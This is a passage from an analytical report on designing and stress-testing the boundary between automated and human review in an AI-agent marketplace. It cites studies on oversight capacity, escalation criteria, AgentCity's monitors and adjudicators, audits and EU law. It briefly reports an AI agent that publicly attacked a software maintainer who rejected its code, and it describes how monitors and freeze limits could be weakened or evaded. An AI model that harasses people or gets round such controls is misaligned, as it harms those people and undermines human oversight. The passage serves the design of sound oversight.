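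Researchers often summarise a replay with a risk–coverage curve. They sort the cases by the software's confidence, let it decide only the most confident tenth, then the most confident fifth, and so on, and record the error rate each time. The area under the curve is roughly the average of these rates, so lower is better. *Oversight Has a Capacity* reports an area of 0.374 for 125 actions by a coding agent, with a variation of only about 0.002 across three runs. To miss no dangerous action, the software had to escalate practically all the safe ones too. Many of the 125 actions were deliberately difficult. A replay of an ordinary week would probably give a better figure, but it would be a poor test of difficult cases if the week had hardly any.

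Replays also leave out any change in agents' behavior under the new rule. If the marketplace lowers its $500 payment limit to $300, a replay will count the past payments between the two amounts, but it will not show agents splitting payments to stay under $300.

### Walking through incidents

In a walkthrough, people apply the written criteria to a real incident, noting what they would need to know at each step. The best recent example is *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (Gomez, Ball and colleagues, 2026), which proposes eight criteria for deciding when an AI incident needs coordination between countries. Governments would use a flowchart to check, among other things, whether AI helped cause the incident, whether it belongs to a pattern, how severe the harm is, whether it is spreading across borders and whether it is irreversible. They would then escalate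 the incident, alert other countries, or take no international action.

They walked ten incidents through the flowchart:

| Outcome | Incidents |
|---|---|
| Escalate | State-sponsored cyber-espionage with Claude Code; mass production of sexualised deepfakes with Grok; psychological harm to chatbot users; a Russian influence campaign; Russian disinformation planted for AI models to learn from |
| Alert | An exposed database on a platform for AI agents; an agent that publicly attacked a software maintainer who had rejected its code |
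| No action | An alleged ricin plot; military targeting systems; a school shooting by someone whose violent chats OpenAI had flagged |

They then changed single facts, such as the number of countries affected or the data available from the developer, to see when the outcome would change. This second step shows which facts the criteria depend on. In the marketplace, a walkthrough of the two-dollar list of empty houses would show that the payment rule sends the sale to a person only if the price exceeds $500, so adding 10,000 more houses to the list would not change the outcome.

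The criteria worked best on sudden, severe events with a clear cause, such as the espionage campaign, and less well on gradual, cumulative harms. The two cumulative incidents, the deepfakes and the psychological harm, escalated only because the assessors treated thousands of separate events as one incident. At the peak, Grok's users produced about 6,700 images an hour. A single image might score two or three on the five-point severity scale, and the criteria require at least four, so a process that assessed each image separately would have escalated none of them.

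Grouping the events did not fully solve the problem. The severity scale measures mostly tangible damage and has no way to add up harm across categories. Both incidents reached level three in several categories, but neither reached level four in any. It was also practically impossible to say whether a particular person would have come to harm without the chatbot. Gomez and colleagues suggest comparing rates of harm with a baseline, in addition to assessing individual cases.

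The paper gives two accounts of why the deepfakes were escalated. In one passage, the images met the severity test when assessed together. In another, the incident did not meet the severity test and was escalated because it was spreading across borders. If the second account is right, the test meant to detect serious harm failed, and the incident was escalated only because it met a different test. An operator doing a walkthrough should therefore record which rule caught each case, as well as whether any rule did.

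Continuing harms are also difficult to handle. A chatbot used worldwide that harms some users every week always meets the condition that harm spreads across borders, so the case would stay escalated forever. Gomez and colleagues recommend setting a normal level of harm and escalating when harm rises above it. The marketplace could do this with complaints about stale data, though it would have to decide how much harm to accept as normal.

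The school shooting shows a different gap. OpenAI had closed an account for violent activity but, according to the paper, did not alert the police because the case fell short of its internal threshold for credible and imminent risk. The flowchart led to no action because AI had not caused the shooting. But an operator would want to study a company's failure to escalate a dangerous case, so the operator's own walkthroughs should include failures of the escalation process.

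Gomez and colleagues chose the ten incidents to cover difficult types, so the five escalations among them don't show how many incidents the criteria would catch in general. They also wrote the criteria they were testing and knew how each incident had developed. They acknowledge that other assessors might judge differently. An operator can run a harder test by asking people who did not write the rules to apply them, and by revealing the facts in the order reviewers would have learned them.

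### Simulating the economy

Unlike replays, simulations can include agents' reactions to the rules. *AgentCity* (Ruan and Zhang, 2026) presents one of the most detailed plans for such a simulation. In its design, agents vote on rules for their joint work, smart contracts enforce the rules, and human adjudicators handle freezes, sanctions and changes to the basic settings.

Software called the Guardian freezes an agent's work when a measurement passes a limit. The default limits are:

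- behaviour that differs from the agent's usual behaviour by more than two standard deviations;
- more than 40 uses of tools in one task;
- more than 120 messages to other agents in one task.

Three freezes within 20 minutes trigger an emergency stop, although agents with the best reputations get up to three more.

Ruan and Zhang used pilot runs to set the limits on tool use and messages. In 99% of legitimate tasks, agents used a tool no more than 32 times and sent no more than 94 messages, and the limits are 25% to 28% above those figures. This keeps false alarms rare but doesn't measure how many harmful tasks the limits would stop. For example, a fraudulent task that needs only ten uses of a tool would pass.

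The limit on unusual behaviour has the opposite problem. If the scores follow a normal distribution, 2.28% of normal behaviour will exceed it. In the marketplace, checking each of the 99,000 automatic decisions once would cause about 2,260 false freezes a day, far more than the reviewers could examine. AgentCity requires two scoring models to agree, which would reduce the number to about 51 a day if their mistakes were independent. But both models read the same text, so the real number would probably be between the two. Ruan and Zhang have not yet checked the 2.28% figure empirically.

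The main experiment would run 200 agents for 200 rounds under four arrangements, from no governance to the full design, with ten runs of each. About 15% of the agents would be adversarial from the start. Halfway through, the experimenters would remove 20 agents with high reputations, declare one finished project defective, and add 15 more hostile agents, five of which would vote as a bloc. Ruan and Zhang state in advance what would count against their theory. For example, they expect the full design to complete at least eight of ten projects, and would regard fewer than five as a failure. Operators would also benefit from stating such criteria in advance.

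Combining the shocks makes the test harsher, but a failure would not show which shock had caused it. Ten runs are also too few to detect anything except very large differences. If the system detected voting blocs 80% of the time, the stated goal, the planned statistical test would have only a 55% chance of confirming that detection was better than a coin toss. The five voters in the bloc also submit identical rankings, which makes them as easy to detect as possible. Ruan and Zhang acknowledge that designing both the attacks and the defences probably makes the defences look better, and call for tests by independent attackers.

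The largest gap in the simulation is that a program with fixed cut-offs stands in for the human adjudicator. Ruan and Zhang set the cut-offs using 30 labelled scenarios: 15 real problems, ten false alarms and five ambiguous cases. They warn that the program may resolve more incidents than a person under time pressure would, so its recovery rate is an upper bound. This is probably right, but a person might do better by finding the underlying cause of a fault, whereas the program repairs every faulty agent in the same way. The recorded decision times are also the program's, so the simulation can't test whether human adjudicators would keep up.

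Ruan and Zhang promise to compare the program with three human evaluators, who would judge 50 alerts chosen at random from the simulation. The comparison would report how much the evaluators agree with each other and with the program. Even if the program matched the people on 45 of the 50 alerts, the true rate of agreement could plausibly be anywhere from 79% to 96%. A sample this size could show that the program is a badly unrealistic adjudicator, but it could not measure a small difference between the program and people.

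The April 2026 paper contains no results from the main experiment, which it describes as in progress. A test of how sensitive the outcomes are to the freeze limits was only planned. No companion paper with either set of results seems to have appeared by early October 2026. The limits are therefore provisional, and operators should not copy them as if they were tested.

### Shadow running

In shadow running, reviewers judge real cases from the machine tier, but the software's rulings still take effect. A reviewer sees the evidence the software used, but not its ruling, and records what she would have decided. The operator then compares the two decisions. Before moving a class of cases to the machine tier, the operator can also run the software on cases that people still decide and compare the results in the same way.

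A disagreement does not prove that the software was wrong. In *Oversight Has a Capacity*, the language model playing a cautious reviewer agreed well with the one playing a strict compliance officer (a kappa of 0.71), but much less with the pragmatic one (0.42). The software's measured performance would therefore depend on which reviewer shadowed it. The paper recommends using the agreement between reviewers as the baseline. If two reviewers disagree with each other in 3% of cases, a 3% disagreement with the software does not indicate a fault.

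Agreement can mislead as well. The marketplace's billing fault produced 300 identical refunds, and a shadow reviewer who saw only those refunds would probably have agreed with the suspension. Shadow reviewers may also take less care because nothing depends on their answers.

An operator might use a second AI model as the shadow reviewer to save on labour. *APort Vault* (2026), a benchmark for the authorisation of payments by agents, shows that the reviewer's accuracy can depend heavily on the model chosen. Two AI judges assessed whether agents had made transfers they were not permitted to make, and ordinary code then checked the judges' answers. Grok 4.6 found 99.1% of the confirmed violations, with three false alarms, while Mistral Medium 3.5 found 64.4% and missed 3,356 violations.

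The weaker judge was right about 97.8% of the transfers it flagged, so an operator who checked only its alarms would have thought it excellent. The two judges agreed well overall, with a kappa of 0.772, but on one of the benchmark's five levels kappa was only 0.167. *APort Vault* was meant to include about 300 cases labelled by people, but its developers did not finish that part in time, so how well the judges match human reviewers is still unknown. Where code can establish the answer, as with a payment limit, an operator should use code instead of a judge.

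### Random audits

A random audit examines decisions after they have taken effect, so the auditor can use complaints and other evidence that arrived later. Its main advantage is that every automatic decision has a known chance of selection, which lets the operator estimate the error rate for the whole machine tier, including cases that nobody found suspicious.

Lonkar's sample sizes for checking calibration also work for audits. After *n* independent audits without an error, the highest error rate *p* that is still plausible at 95% confidence satisfies

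(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives approximately *p* = 3/*n*.

If 3,000 audits find no errors, the error rate could still be as high as about 0.1%, or 99 wrong decisions a day among 99,000. The audits would take 300 hours and cost about $15,000 at $5 each.

If the auditors find three errors in the 3,000, the best estimate of the error rate is 0.1%, with a plausible range of about 0.02% to 0.29%, or 20 to 290 wrong decisions a day.

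An operator might require 3,000 audits without a single error as a pass condition. But a system with a true error rate of 0.03%, well below the 0.1% limit, would pass only 41% of the time. The operator could instead audit about 7,750 decisions, more than twice as many, and allow up to three errors. This gives the same 95% assurance that the error rate is below the limit, and the same system would pass 79% of the time.

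These calculations assume that the auditor recognises every error. If she notices only 60% of them, 3,000 clean audits rule out error rates above 0.17% (about 165 wrong decisions a day) instead of 0.1%. The operator can estimate how many she misses by having a second person audit some of the same cases, though two people with the same incomplete evidence may miss the same errors.

Rare decisions need their own sample. The marketplace suspends about 144 sellers a day, so 3,000 audits drawn from all automatic decisions would include only four or five suspensions. If the operator audits 300 suspensions separately and finds no errors, it can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% are wrong, which is at most one or two a day. The marketplace would produce that many suspensions in just over two days.

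Audits are also slow to detect a new fault. Suppose the operator audits 100 automatic decisions a day, or about one in 1,000. A fault that affects 1% of decisions makes 990 errors a day, and the auditors need three days for a 95% chance of seeing one. A fault that affects 0.1% makes 99 errors a day, and the auditors need 30 days for the same chance. In both cases, about 3,000 wrong decisions take effect in that time. Only more frequent sampling reduces that number. A burst of 47 wrong decisions, the number of liquidations at Aave, would have only about a 5% chance of appearing in the sample.

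### Seeded cases

A seeded case is a test case that the operator writes and places among the real ones. Because the operator wrote it, they know the right answer, which is missing for the real cases. Anthropic's experiment with a dangerous command among harmless ones used this method.

Suppose reviewers catch 80 of 100 seeded errors. The true catch rate need not be 80%, because another 100 cases would give a somewhat different number. A common formula for the plausible range, named after the statistician Edwin Wilson, is

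(*x* + *z*²/2*n* ± *z*√(*x*(1 − *x*)/*n* + *z*²/4*n*²)) / (1 + *z*²/*n*),

where *x* is the observed rate, *n* is the number of seeded cases, and *z* is 1.96 for 95% confidence. With *x* = 0.8 and *n* = 100, the range is about 71% to 87%. If 100 of the marketplace's 1,000 daily drafts are wrong, reviewers could be missing anywhere from 13 to 29 of them.

If reviewers catch 80 of 100 seeds in March and 70 of 100 in April, the drop could easily be due to chance. To have an 80% chance of detecting a real fall from 80% to 70%, an operator needs about 290 seeds a month. At six minutes each, those seeds add 29 hours of work.

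If the operator puts seeded frauds directly into the reviewers' queue, it tests only the reviewers. To test both the routing rule and the reviewers, it has to insert the frauds before the routing rule. Suppose the rule escalates 60 of 100 seeded frauds and the reviewers refuse 48 of those. The reviewers caught 80% of the frauds they saw, but the system stopped only 48% of all the seeded frauds.

The operator should also seed correct drafts that look suspicious, because otherwise a reviewer could get a perfect score by refusing everything. It should leave out questions on which competent reviewers disagree, or score them separately. If three out of five reviewers call a market report worthless, the operator cannot tell from this whether the other two are doing their jobs badly.

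Seeds can also change the behaviour they measure. In the marketplace, a few seeds a day hardly affect this behaviour, because a tenth of the drafts are already wrong. If only one draft in 1,000 were wrong, ten seeds a day would make errors eleven times as common, and reviewers would have more reason to look for them. The measured catch rate could then be much higher than the rate for real errors. Reviewers may also learn to spot seeds by a strange seller name or an account with no history, so the operator has to build them from real cases. The operator also has to make sure the software stops each seed before it moves money or suspends anyone.

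AgentCity relies on a signal of careless reviewing that takes less work to collect. It raises an alert if an adjudicator approves more than 95% of cases over 30 days, or more than 20 cases in a row. Ruan and Zhang estimate that someone who properly approves 85% of cases has about a 4% chance of a false alert in that time. But 4% is the chance that one particular series of 20 decisions contains only approvals. Over 1,000 decisions, the expected number of approval streaks longer than 20 is about five for such a reviewer. It is about eleven in the marketplace, where a perfect reviewer would approve 90% of cases. The alert would therefore flag nearly everyone, whereas seeded cases could distinguish careful reviewers from careless ones.

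The same paper estimates that a human adjudicator would detect a hidden backdoor in a new smart contract 30% to 50% of the time, but it has no measurements to support this. An operator could measure the rate by giving adjudicators contracts with planted backdoors and counting how many they find.

### Live trials

A live trial applies two versions of the boundary and assigns cases to them at random, so the operator can attribute a difference in outcomes to the boundary.

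One of the largest trials of routing by risk score, the Swedish MASAI trial, randomly assigned about 106,000 women in breast cancer screening to one of two procedures. In the standard procedure, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the second, an AI system gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. Radiologists in the second procedure also saw the AI's score and its marks on suspicious areas.

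Screening found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 5.0 without it, and the number of readings fell by 44%. The more important test of a routing rule is whether it causes radiologists to miss cancers, so the trial also counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose between screenings. Results published in *The Lancet* in 2026 showed 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without it. The difference could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from about a third fewer interval cancers with AI to 18% more. The upper end of that range was within the limit the researchers had set beforehand.

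MASAI supports the idea that a risk score can reduce experts' workload without worsening results. However, it did not test a machine tier, because at least one radiologist still read every mammogram. It also can't separate the effect of the routing from that of the marks on the images. And a fraudulent agent might change how it appears in order to lower its score, which cancers don't do.

Even with more than 50,000 women in each group, the trial's result for a rare harm was imprecise. Marketplace operators could have the same problem when they test for serious fraud. They have many cases, but serious frauds may be far rarer than interval cancers.

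Ordinary errors are much easier to test in a trial. Suppose the operator takes the 500 cases a day that fall between 95% and 96.6% confidence, sends a random half to reviewers, and leaves the rest to the machine. After ten days, each group has 2,500 cases. If independent auditors later find 105 wrong rulings in the automatic group and 50 in the reviewed group, review prevented errors in 2.2% of cases, with a plausible range of 1.2% to 3.2%.

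The two groups must not affect each other, but if they share a queue, sending more cases to people in one group lengthens the wait for everyone. To test different loads, the operator could assign whole days at random to one version or the other, or give each version its own reviewers. Agents may also learn which version applies to them and adapt.

Random assignment also means some sellers lose a review they would otherwise have had. The operator should restrict trials to decisions it can undo, give both groups the same right of appeal, and stop the trial if errors exceed a limit set beforehand.

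### A protocol for the marketplace

The hypothetical marketplace could begin with a replay and a walkthrough, since these may expose faults that need no further testing. It would then run four trials of the boundary. Off-duty reviewers would handle copies of old cases mixed with seeds, so no real seller has to wait. Reid and colleagues recommend limiting each reviewer's load, and the trials should use the same limits as daily operation.

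| Trial | Set-up | Pass conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Normal load | 41.7 cases an hour, with 100 seeded errors over the whole trial | Reviewers decide 95% of cases within 30 minutes and catch at least 80 seeds |
| Tripled load | 125 cases an hour for one hour, repeated on ten days with ten seeds in each surge | Reviewers start 95% of urgent cases within ten minutes, clear the backlog within six hours and catch at least 80 of the 100 seeds |
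| Unseen disputes | Ten new kinds of dispute, with five versions of each | For at least nine kinds, a person sees the problem while the operator can still undo the decision |
| Smallest shock | Growing disturbances until a condition fails | The breaking point is beyond anything the operator expects in a year |

By Erlang's formula, the marketplace should narrowly pass the first time limit, with about 96% of cases decided within 30 minutes. If the escalation rate rose from 1% to 1.1%, that share would drop to about 83% and the marketplace would fail. The operator should therefore record the escalation rate during the trial, because a marketplace that passes at 1% could fail in a slightly busier month.

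In the tripled-load test, the five reviewers would need about nine hours to clear the backlog, so the marketplace passes only if it calls in a sixth. The order in which reviewers take cases matters even more. If a tenth of the cases are urgent and reviewers always take them first, an urgent case waits less than two minutes on average, even when all the reviewers are busy. Some urgent cases will wait more than an hour if reviewers take cases in order of arrival. The trial should include urgent cases with misleading labels, since priority only helps if the software recognises that a case is urgent.

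People who have never seen the routing rule should write the unseen disputes. One might involve the seller who insures refunds without reserves, and another a buyer who resells a dataset and then claims it never arrived. The trial uses ten kinds of dispute because a rule that misses one version of a dispute will probably miss the rest, so fifty versions would be closer to one test than to fifty. Even if the rule handles nine of the ten correctly, that result is compatible with a true success rate as low as about 56%, so the trial can expose a weak boundary but can't certify that a boundary is strong.

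To find the smallest shock that breaks the system, the operator starts with one that breaks it and one that does not, then keeps testing the midpoint between the smallest failing shock and the largest passing one. Suppose the system fails if any case waits more than an hour for a reviewer. After an hour with *m* times the usual arrivals, 41.7*m* − 50 cases are waiting, and the last one waits (41.7*m* − 50)/50 hours. The system fails at three times the usual load and passes at twice. It fails at 2.5 times and passes at 2.25, and the search closes in on 2.4. Because arrivals vary by chance, the operator has to repeat each step many times in a simulation and then confirm the result with real reviewers.

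The search for shocks that break this marketplace should cover staffing as well as load. The smallest is a single unfilled post among the five reviewers. The remaining four can decide 960 cases a day, but 1,000 arrive, so the backlog grows by about 40 cases a day even without a surge.

A similar search can find the largest fault that the machine tier's circuit breaker would miss. Suppose the breaker stops automatic suspensions at the tenth in any ten-minute period, and a faulty rule raises the average from one per period to three. A period would reach ten by chance only about once every six days, and by then the rule would have wrongly suspended about 1,800 sellers. The operator could lower the limit to six, which would usually stop the same fault within about two hours but cause a false alarm roughly every twelve days.

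After any such change, the operator has to rerun all the trials, including those the marketplace passed, because a new safeguard can interfere with an old one. The operator also needs new kinds of dispute each time, because once the designers have written a rule for the refund insurance, that case can only show whether the rule works.

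## Who may set and move the boundary

When a stress test fails, someone has to change a limit, and the change can benefit some people and harm others. Lowering the marketplace's threshold from 96.6% to 95% sends 500 fewer cases a day to reviewers, which saves the operator $2,500 in labour. If review prevents errors in 2.2% of these cases, as in the example of a live trial, 11 more wrong rulings take effect each day. If each one costs a seller or client $500 and the operator $50, the operator gains a net $1,950 a day, while its customers lose $5,500 and gain only about $1,000 from faster rulings.

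A manager who is accountable only for the length of the queue would have good reason to make that change, and might never see the damage. The operator should therefore treat the threshold as a governance decision. The person responsible for it should be accountable for wrong rulings as well as waiting times.

### Recording a threshold

Akhtar and Freeman (2026), in *Contestable Agents for Data Governance*, make the same point about a more routine decision, how to label data from heating and cooling equipment. They propose that a model first estimate how likely each label is to be right. A human steward would then give likely labels a short review and doubtful ones a full review, in which AI agents argue for and against each candidate label. In their invented example of a site with 247 data points, 229 would get the short review and 18 the full one. They write that the threshold between the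 two "is itself a governance decision". It needs a named owner, and the system must store it with every record it affects.

A steward approves every label in this design, so the threshold only determines how closely she looks. In the marketplace it determines whether anyone looks at all, so the case for a named owner is stronger there. Akhtar and Freeman have not built the triage step, so they argue for recording thresholds but offer no evidence of how well it works in practice.

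Storing the threshold with each decision makes it possible to repair mistakes. If the marketplace learns that the 95% threshold it used for two weeks was too low, it can retrieve the roughly 7,000 rulings that went unreviewed under that threshold.

Akhtar and Freeman do not ask for a review date, but a number can become dangerous simply because nobody looks at it. Aave's reference rate had gone more than a year without an update when software tried to correct it. An entry in the marketplace's records might look like this:

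| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Version | 14, replacing version 13 (96.6%) |
| Rule | Rulings below 95% confidence go to a person |
| Owner | Head of dispute resolution |
| Reason | Reviewers can handle 1,200 cases a day, and version 13 sent them 1,500 |
| Evidence | Ten-day trial with 2,500 cases in each group |
| Expires | After three months, or when the software's model changes |

If nobody renews version 14, version 13 returns, so the looser rule cannot stay in force through neglect once its evidence is out of date. Under version 13, the reviewers would get 300 more cases a day than they can handle. The operator therefore needs a reminder some weeks before the expiry date, and a plan for finding more staff if the evidence does not support a renewal.

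The owner must also be unable to rewrite the history. Akhtar and Freeman recommend database permissions that let users add entries but not change or delete them. Their demonstration program does not do this yet. It overwrites an argument when someone edits it a second time.

### AgentCity's adjudicators

AgentCity has some of the most detailed rules for changing limits. Ruan and Zhang let agents vote on budgets, deadlines and quality standards for their work. Only people may set what the paper calls constitutional parameters, such as the limits that trigger a freeze or the deposits agents must put up.

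A team of at least five human adjudicators, with seven recommended, controls these parameters. To change one, an adjudicator signs the new value and attaches a written justification. Software checks the signature, looks for a conflict of interest and confirms that the value lies within a fixed range. It then records the old value, the new one and who made the change. If the team replaces the model that measures unusual behaviour, the system requires a new calibration.

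Ruan and Zhang also place limits on the adjudicators:

- Nobody may rule on a project in which their own agent takes part.
- Nobody may be the sole approver of more than two consecutive decisions of the same type.
- Each adjudicator puts up a deposit, which a two-thirds vote of the others can take away.
- An automatic watchdog raises an alert if an adjudicator weakens parameters more than three times in 30 days, and a second alert freezes the system.

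The team therefore has some oversight, but the watchdog counts changes without considering their size. An adjudicator could raise the limit on unusual behaviour from two standard deviations to five, the limit on tool use from 40 to 200, and the limit on messages from 120 to 500. All three values are within the permitted ranges, and three changes are too few to trigger an alert. If scores follow a normal distribution, only about one in 3.5 million exceeds five standard deviations, so freezes for unusual behaviour would almost stop.

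The update procedure, as written, checks only one adjudicator's signature. Ruan and Zhang calculate that bribing five of seven adjudicators on a $100,000 project would cost at least $71,429, because each has a deposit of $14,286. Someone who only wanted to weaken the limits might need to bribe just one. Requiring a second signature for every change that weakens a limit would make this harder. The watchdog could also replay past cases under the new values and raise an alert if far fewer would lead to a freeze.

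These repairs would still leave the team's judgement unchecked. Ruan and Zhang assume that enough adjudicators are competent and act in good faith, and acknowledge that otherwise the process becomes a rubber stamp.

*From Logic Monopoly to Social Contract* (2026) proposes instead that a Human Committee of stakeholders, ethicists and legal experts write a charter for the whole system. Human overseers can then use the charter to intervene even when the agents have agreed on something efficient but unethical. A marketplace could adapt this by letting a committee of buyers, sellers and outsiders set the permitted ranges, while its staff choose values within them. The sellers harmed by wrongful suspensions would then have a say in how many to accept. But a committee that meets every three months can't respond to a fault that does its damage in two minutes, so staff would still need the power to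 stop automatic decisions in an emergency.

### What the law requires of reviewers

European law does not set a confidence threshold for governance decisions, but it does restrict who may make some of them and how.

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, remain aware of automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. Article 26 requires organisations using these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

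Whether a reviewer interprets a score correctly can depend on how it is displayed. In Akhtar and Freeman's demonstration, two labels were nearly tied at 0.045 and 0.044, but the program rescaled the scores and displayed them as 1.00 and 0.99. A reviewer could easily mistake 1.00 for certainty.

Article 14 does not generally require a person to approve each decision, so it leaves room for a machine tier. It also sets no time limit for a review. The reversibility window in Besanson's SARC is one designer's way of turning the article into a check that software can run.

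These duties do not apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for systems in listed areas such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

An agent marketplace does not count as high-risk merely because agents trade in it, and the Act's entry on credit scoring exempts fraud detection. But two other entries could apply. One covers AI that makes decisions about ending work-related contracts, which might include suspending a freelancer who works through an agent. The other covers AI that helps resolve disputes in a way similar to a court, including in alternative dispute resolution. A marketplace whose rulings have legal effects for the parties should get legal advice before automating them.

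Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, already gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or made with the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person must still be able to get human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

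In its SCHUFA judgment of December 2023, the Court of Justice of the EU held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision when a lender "draws strongly" on it. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, had scored a woman whom a lender then refused a loan. The agency argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. If the court had accepted this argument, the agency could have escaped the rules because it made no loans, while the lender might have been unable to explain the score.

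Under the judgment, if a marketplace buys reputation scores from another company and excludes sellers who score badly, the company that calculates the scores may be the one making the decision in law. The same reasoning could extend to a human tier in which reviewers almost always follow a fraud score. European data protection authorities advise that a token gesture is not enough and that the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the result. To show that its reviewers meet this standard, an operator could report how often they catch seeded errors, which is better evidence than their approval rate.

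Article 22 protects human beings, so neither an AI agent nor a company that owns one can invoke it. A sole trader who loses a week's income to an automatic suspension has a plausible claim, but a four-cent refund is very unlikely to count as significant. If the contract exception applies, software may impose the suspension as long as a person can reconsider it.

The EU's Digital Services Act may fit such a marketplace better. Under Article 20, all but small online platforms must let users complain about account suspensions. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means.

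California's September 2026 ban on firing decisions made by AI alone requires employers to involve a person in the decision to dismiss someone. Suspending a seller's agent ends access to a market, not a job, so the ban would probably not apply to the marketplace unless the seller was legally its employee. It would matter more to a company whose agents manage its staff. As with Article 22, much depends on what the person does. A manager who signs every dismissal the software proposes may comply with the ban but gives the employee little protection.

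### Two international positions

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial regulators, published a consultation report on AI in finance in 2026. According to Erik P's *Response to Consultation*, the report considers real-time human monitoring of agents' decisions impractical at scale. Erik P, an individual practitioner, objects that the report then relies on human oversight and on accountability after the fact to fill the gap.

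His alternative is for software to check every important action as it happens, much as a cash machine checks a card, a PIN and an account before it pays out. An action would need valid proof of identity, authorisation, consent and liability, and would leave a receipt that nobody can secretly alter. Any change to the agent's model, tools or settings would cancel its authorisation. These checks would stop a payment that nobody had authorised, but the marketplace still would not know whether 300 identical refunds were fraud or its own billing fault, because a wrongful suspension can have all the right credentials. Erik P has patent applications in this area, so he has an interest in seeing such checks adopted.

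*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) addresses similar questions. It had more than 100 contributors from 13 countries and followed a meeting in Singapore in May. A companion report on agents recommends that people make decisions at defined points, depending on an action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. They might approve single actions, monitor agents as they work, review actions in batches or use AI to help with oversight.

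The report cites four triggers for human approval from a framework by Singapore's media and technology regulator: high stakes, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour, and limits set by the user. In the marketplace, a permanent suspension would probably meet at least one, while most ten-cent payments would meet none. User-set limits differ from the other triggers because they usually govern an owner's own agent. A seller should not be able to decide which of its suspected frauds get reviewed.

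Casper and Mindermann also support relaxing approval requirements as agents demonstrate reliability, so that autonomy is "earned rather than granted by default". The principle does not specify how many correct decisions are enough or who should count them, so operators have no standard for deciding when to relax the requirements. The report concludes that governance lags behind the way autonomy is granted and adjusted.

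### Pressures on the line

A backlog creates strong pressure to automate because everyone can see it. Reviewers complain, sellers ask where their money is, and a dashboard shows the wait in minutes. The 11 extra wrong rulings a day go unnoticed among nearly 100,000 others. Competition adds to the pressure, since a seller can easily compare how fast two marketplaces release payments but can hardly compare their rates of wrongful suspension.

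Erik P lists the same problem among the obstacles to safer agents. Security controls slow deployment, so companies skip them unless someone enforces them. Companies that sell agents have also argued for fewer approvals. Casper and Mindermann report that Microsoft told a US standards agency that only high-impact or uncertain actions should go to human reviewers. Anthropic made automatic approval the default in its coding tool after its testers missed most dangerous commands. These companies benefit commercially from fewer interruptions, but the evidence of approval fatigue also supports their argument.

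People also move the boundary informally. Casper and Mindermann cite Anthropic measurements in which experienced users approved more actions automatically but interrupted the agent more often. If marketplace reviewers did something similar, they would approve routine cases at a glance, and the boundary would move without anyone choosing or recording the change, even though the written threshold stayed the same.

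Incidents push operators to escalate more decisions, often abruptly. Suppose a fraud costs the marketplace's customers $200,000 and the operator doubles the escalation rate to 2% the next morning. Reviewers now get 2,000 cases a day, which would require at least nine people on duty at all hours. With five, the backlog grows by 800 cases a day, and the next fraud may go unread. The operator would do better to pause the affected type of decision until it understands the fault.

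The response can also be too narrow. After a fraud in data sales, an operator may send every large data sale to a person for review but leave the same weakness in the market for small jobs.

### Rules for changing the threshold

One way to resist these pressures is to let any senior reviewer immediately send more cases to people, but to require evidence before sending fewer. A needless review usually wastes a few minutes, while a missed escalation can do far more harm. This rule also fits the principle in the Singapore report that agents should earn their autonomy.

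Evidence accumulates faster for common decisions. Within days, the marketplace's suspensions could supply the 299 error-free cases needed to show an error rate below 1%. A type of dispute that arises 20 times a month would take 15 months, and if the software's model changed twice a year, the count would restart each time and never reach 299. People would then keep deciding these disputes indefinitely, which may be acceptable because reviewing them takes only two hours a month.

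The larger problem is that review requirements accumulate. Each incident adds one, and the evidence for removing one is slow to collect, so the queue grows and reviewers have less time for each case. The rule also needs a careful definition of "tighter". Requiring a person to approve every payment hold sends more cases to people, but a fraudster may get the money before anyone looks, so the tighter rule for holds may be the one that lets software act immediately.

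An operator under pressure could also keep repeating the test until the software passed. Software with a true error rate of 1% has about a 5% chance of getting through 299 cases without an error. Over ten attempts, it has a 40% chance of passing at least once. The operator therefore has to record every attempt, including the failures.

A second method lets software move the threshold within fixed limits, as in Wang and Rachev's simulation, where the threshold adjusts to the queue. The marketplace might let it move between 95% and 97%, depending on how busy the reviewers are. The threshold can then change at any hour without a meeting when disputes surge, and it moves back when the surge ends.

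The lower limit then matters more than the usual setting, because an attacker can try to reach it. If the threshold could fall to 90%, someone might flood the queue with trivial disputes and then submit a fraudulent payment that the software is 91% confident in releasing. With a lower limit of 95%, that payment would always go to a person. An operator should choose a limit it could accept all the time, since a permanently understaffed marketplace will always operate there. An alert when the threshold is at the limit more than a tenth of the time would show that the operator needs more reviewers or an openly looser rule.

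Automatic adjustment also makes decisions harder to explain. Two sellers with identical cases may get different treatment because one case arrived during a busy hour. Unless the system stores the exact threshold with each case, as Akhtar and Freeman recommend, the operator cannot tell a seller why nobody reviewed their suspension. Limits on adjustment can also be too wide to help, as in AgentCity, where the lowest and highest settings for unusual behaviour amount to almost different systems.

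The third method requires someone outside the operator's chain of command to test a change before it takes effect. That person could choose the audit sample, write new kinds of dispute and keep the record of failed attempts. This method deals most directly with the conflict of interest in the first example, where the operator gained $1,950 a day from a change that cost its customers more than twice as much.

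Independent testing is expensive because 3,000 audits by the marketplace's own reviewers cost $15,000, and outside experts would probably charge more. If testing takes 30 days, an operator that wants to loosen the boundary from 96.6% to 95% also gives up $75,000 in labour savings while it waits. An operator tightening the boundary in the other direction should test after the change, because the same delay would allow about 330 avoidable errors.

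A small marketplace may be unable to pay for an outside test each time it adjusts a refund rule. It could reserve these tests for permanent suspensions and other decisions that it can't easily undo, and have a second staff member check the rest. The choice of tester also needs care, because a firm that depends on the operator for repeat business has a reason to pass it, and any tester who learns the exact limits has information that a dishonest seller would pay for.
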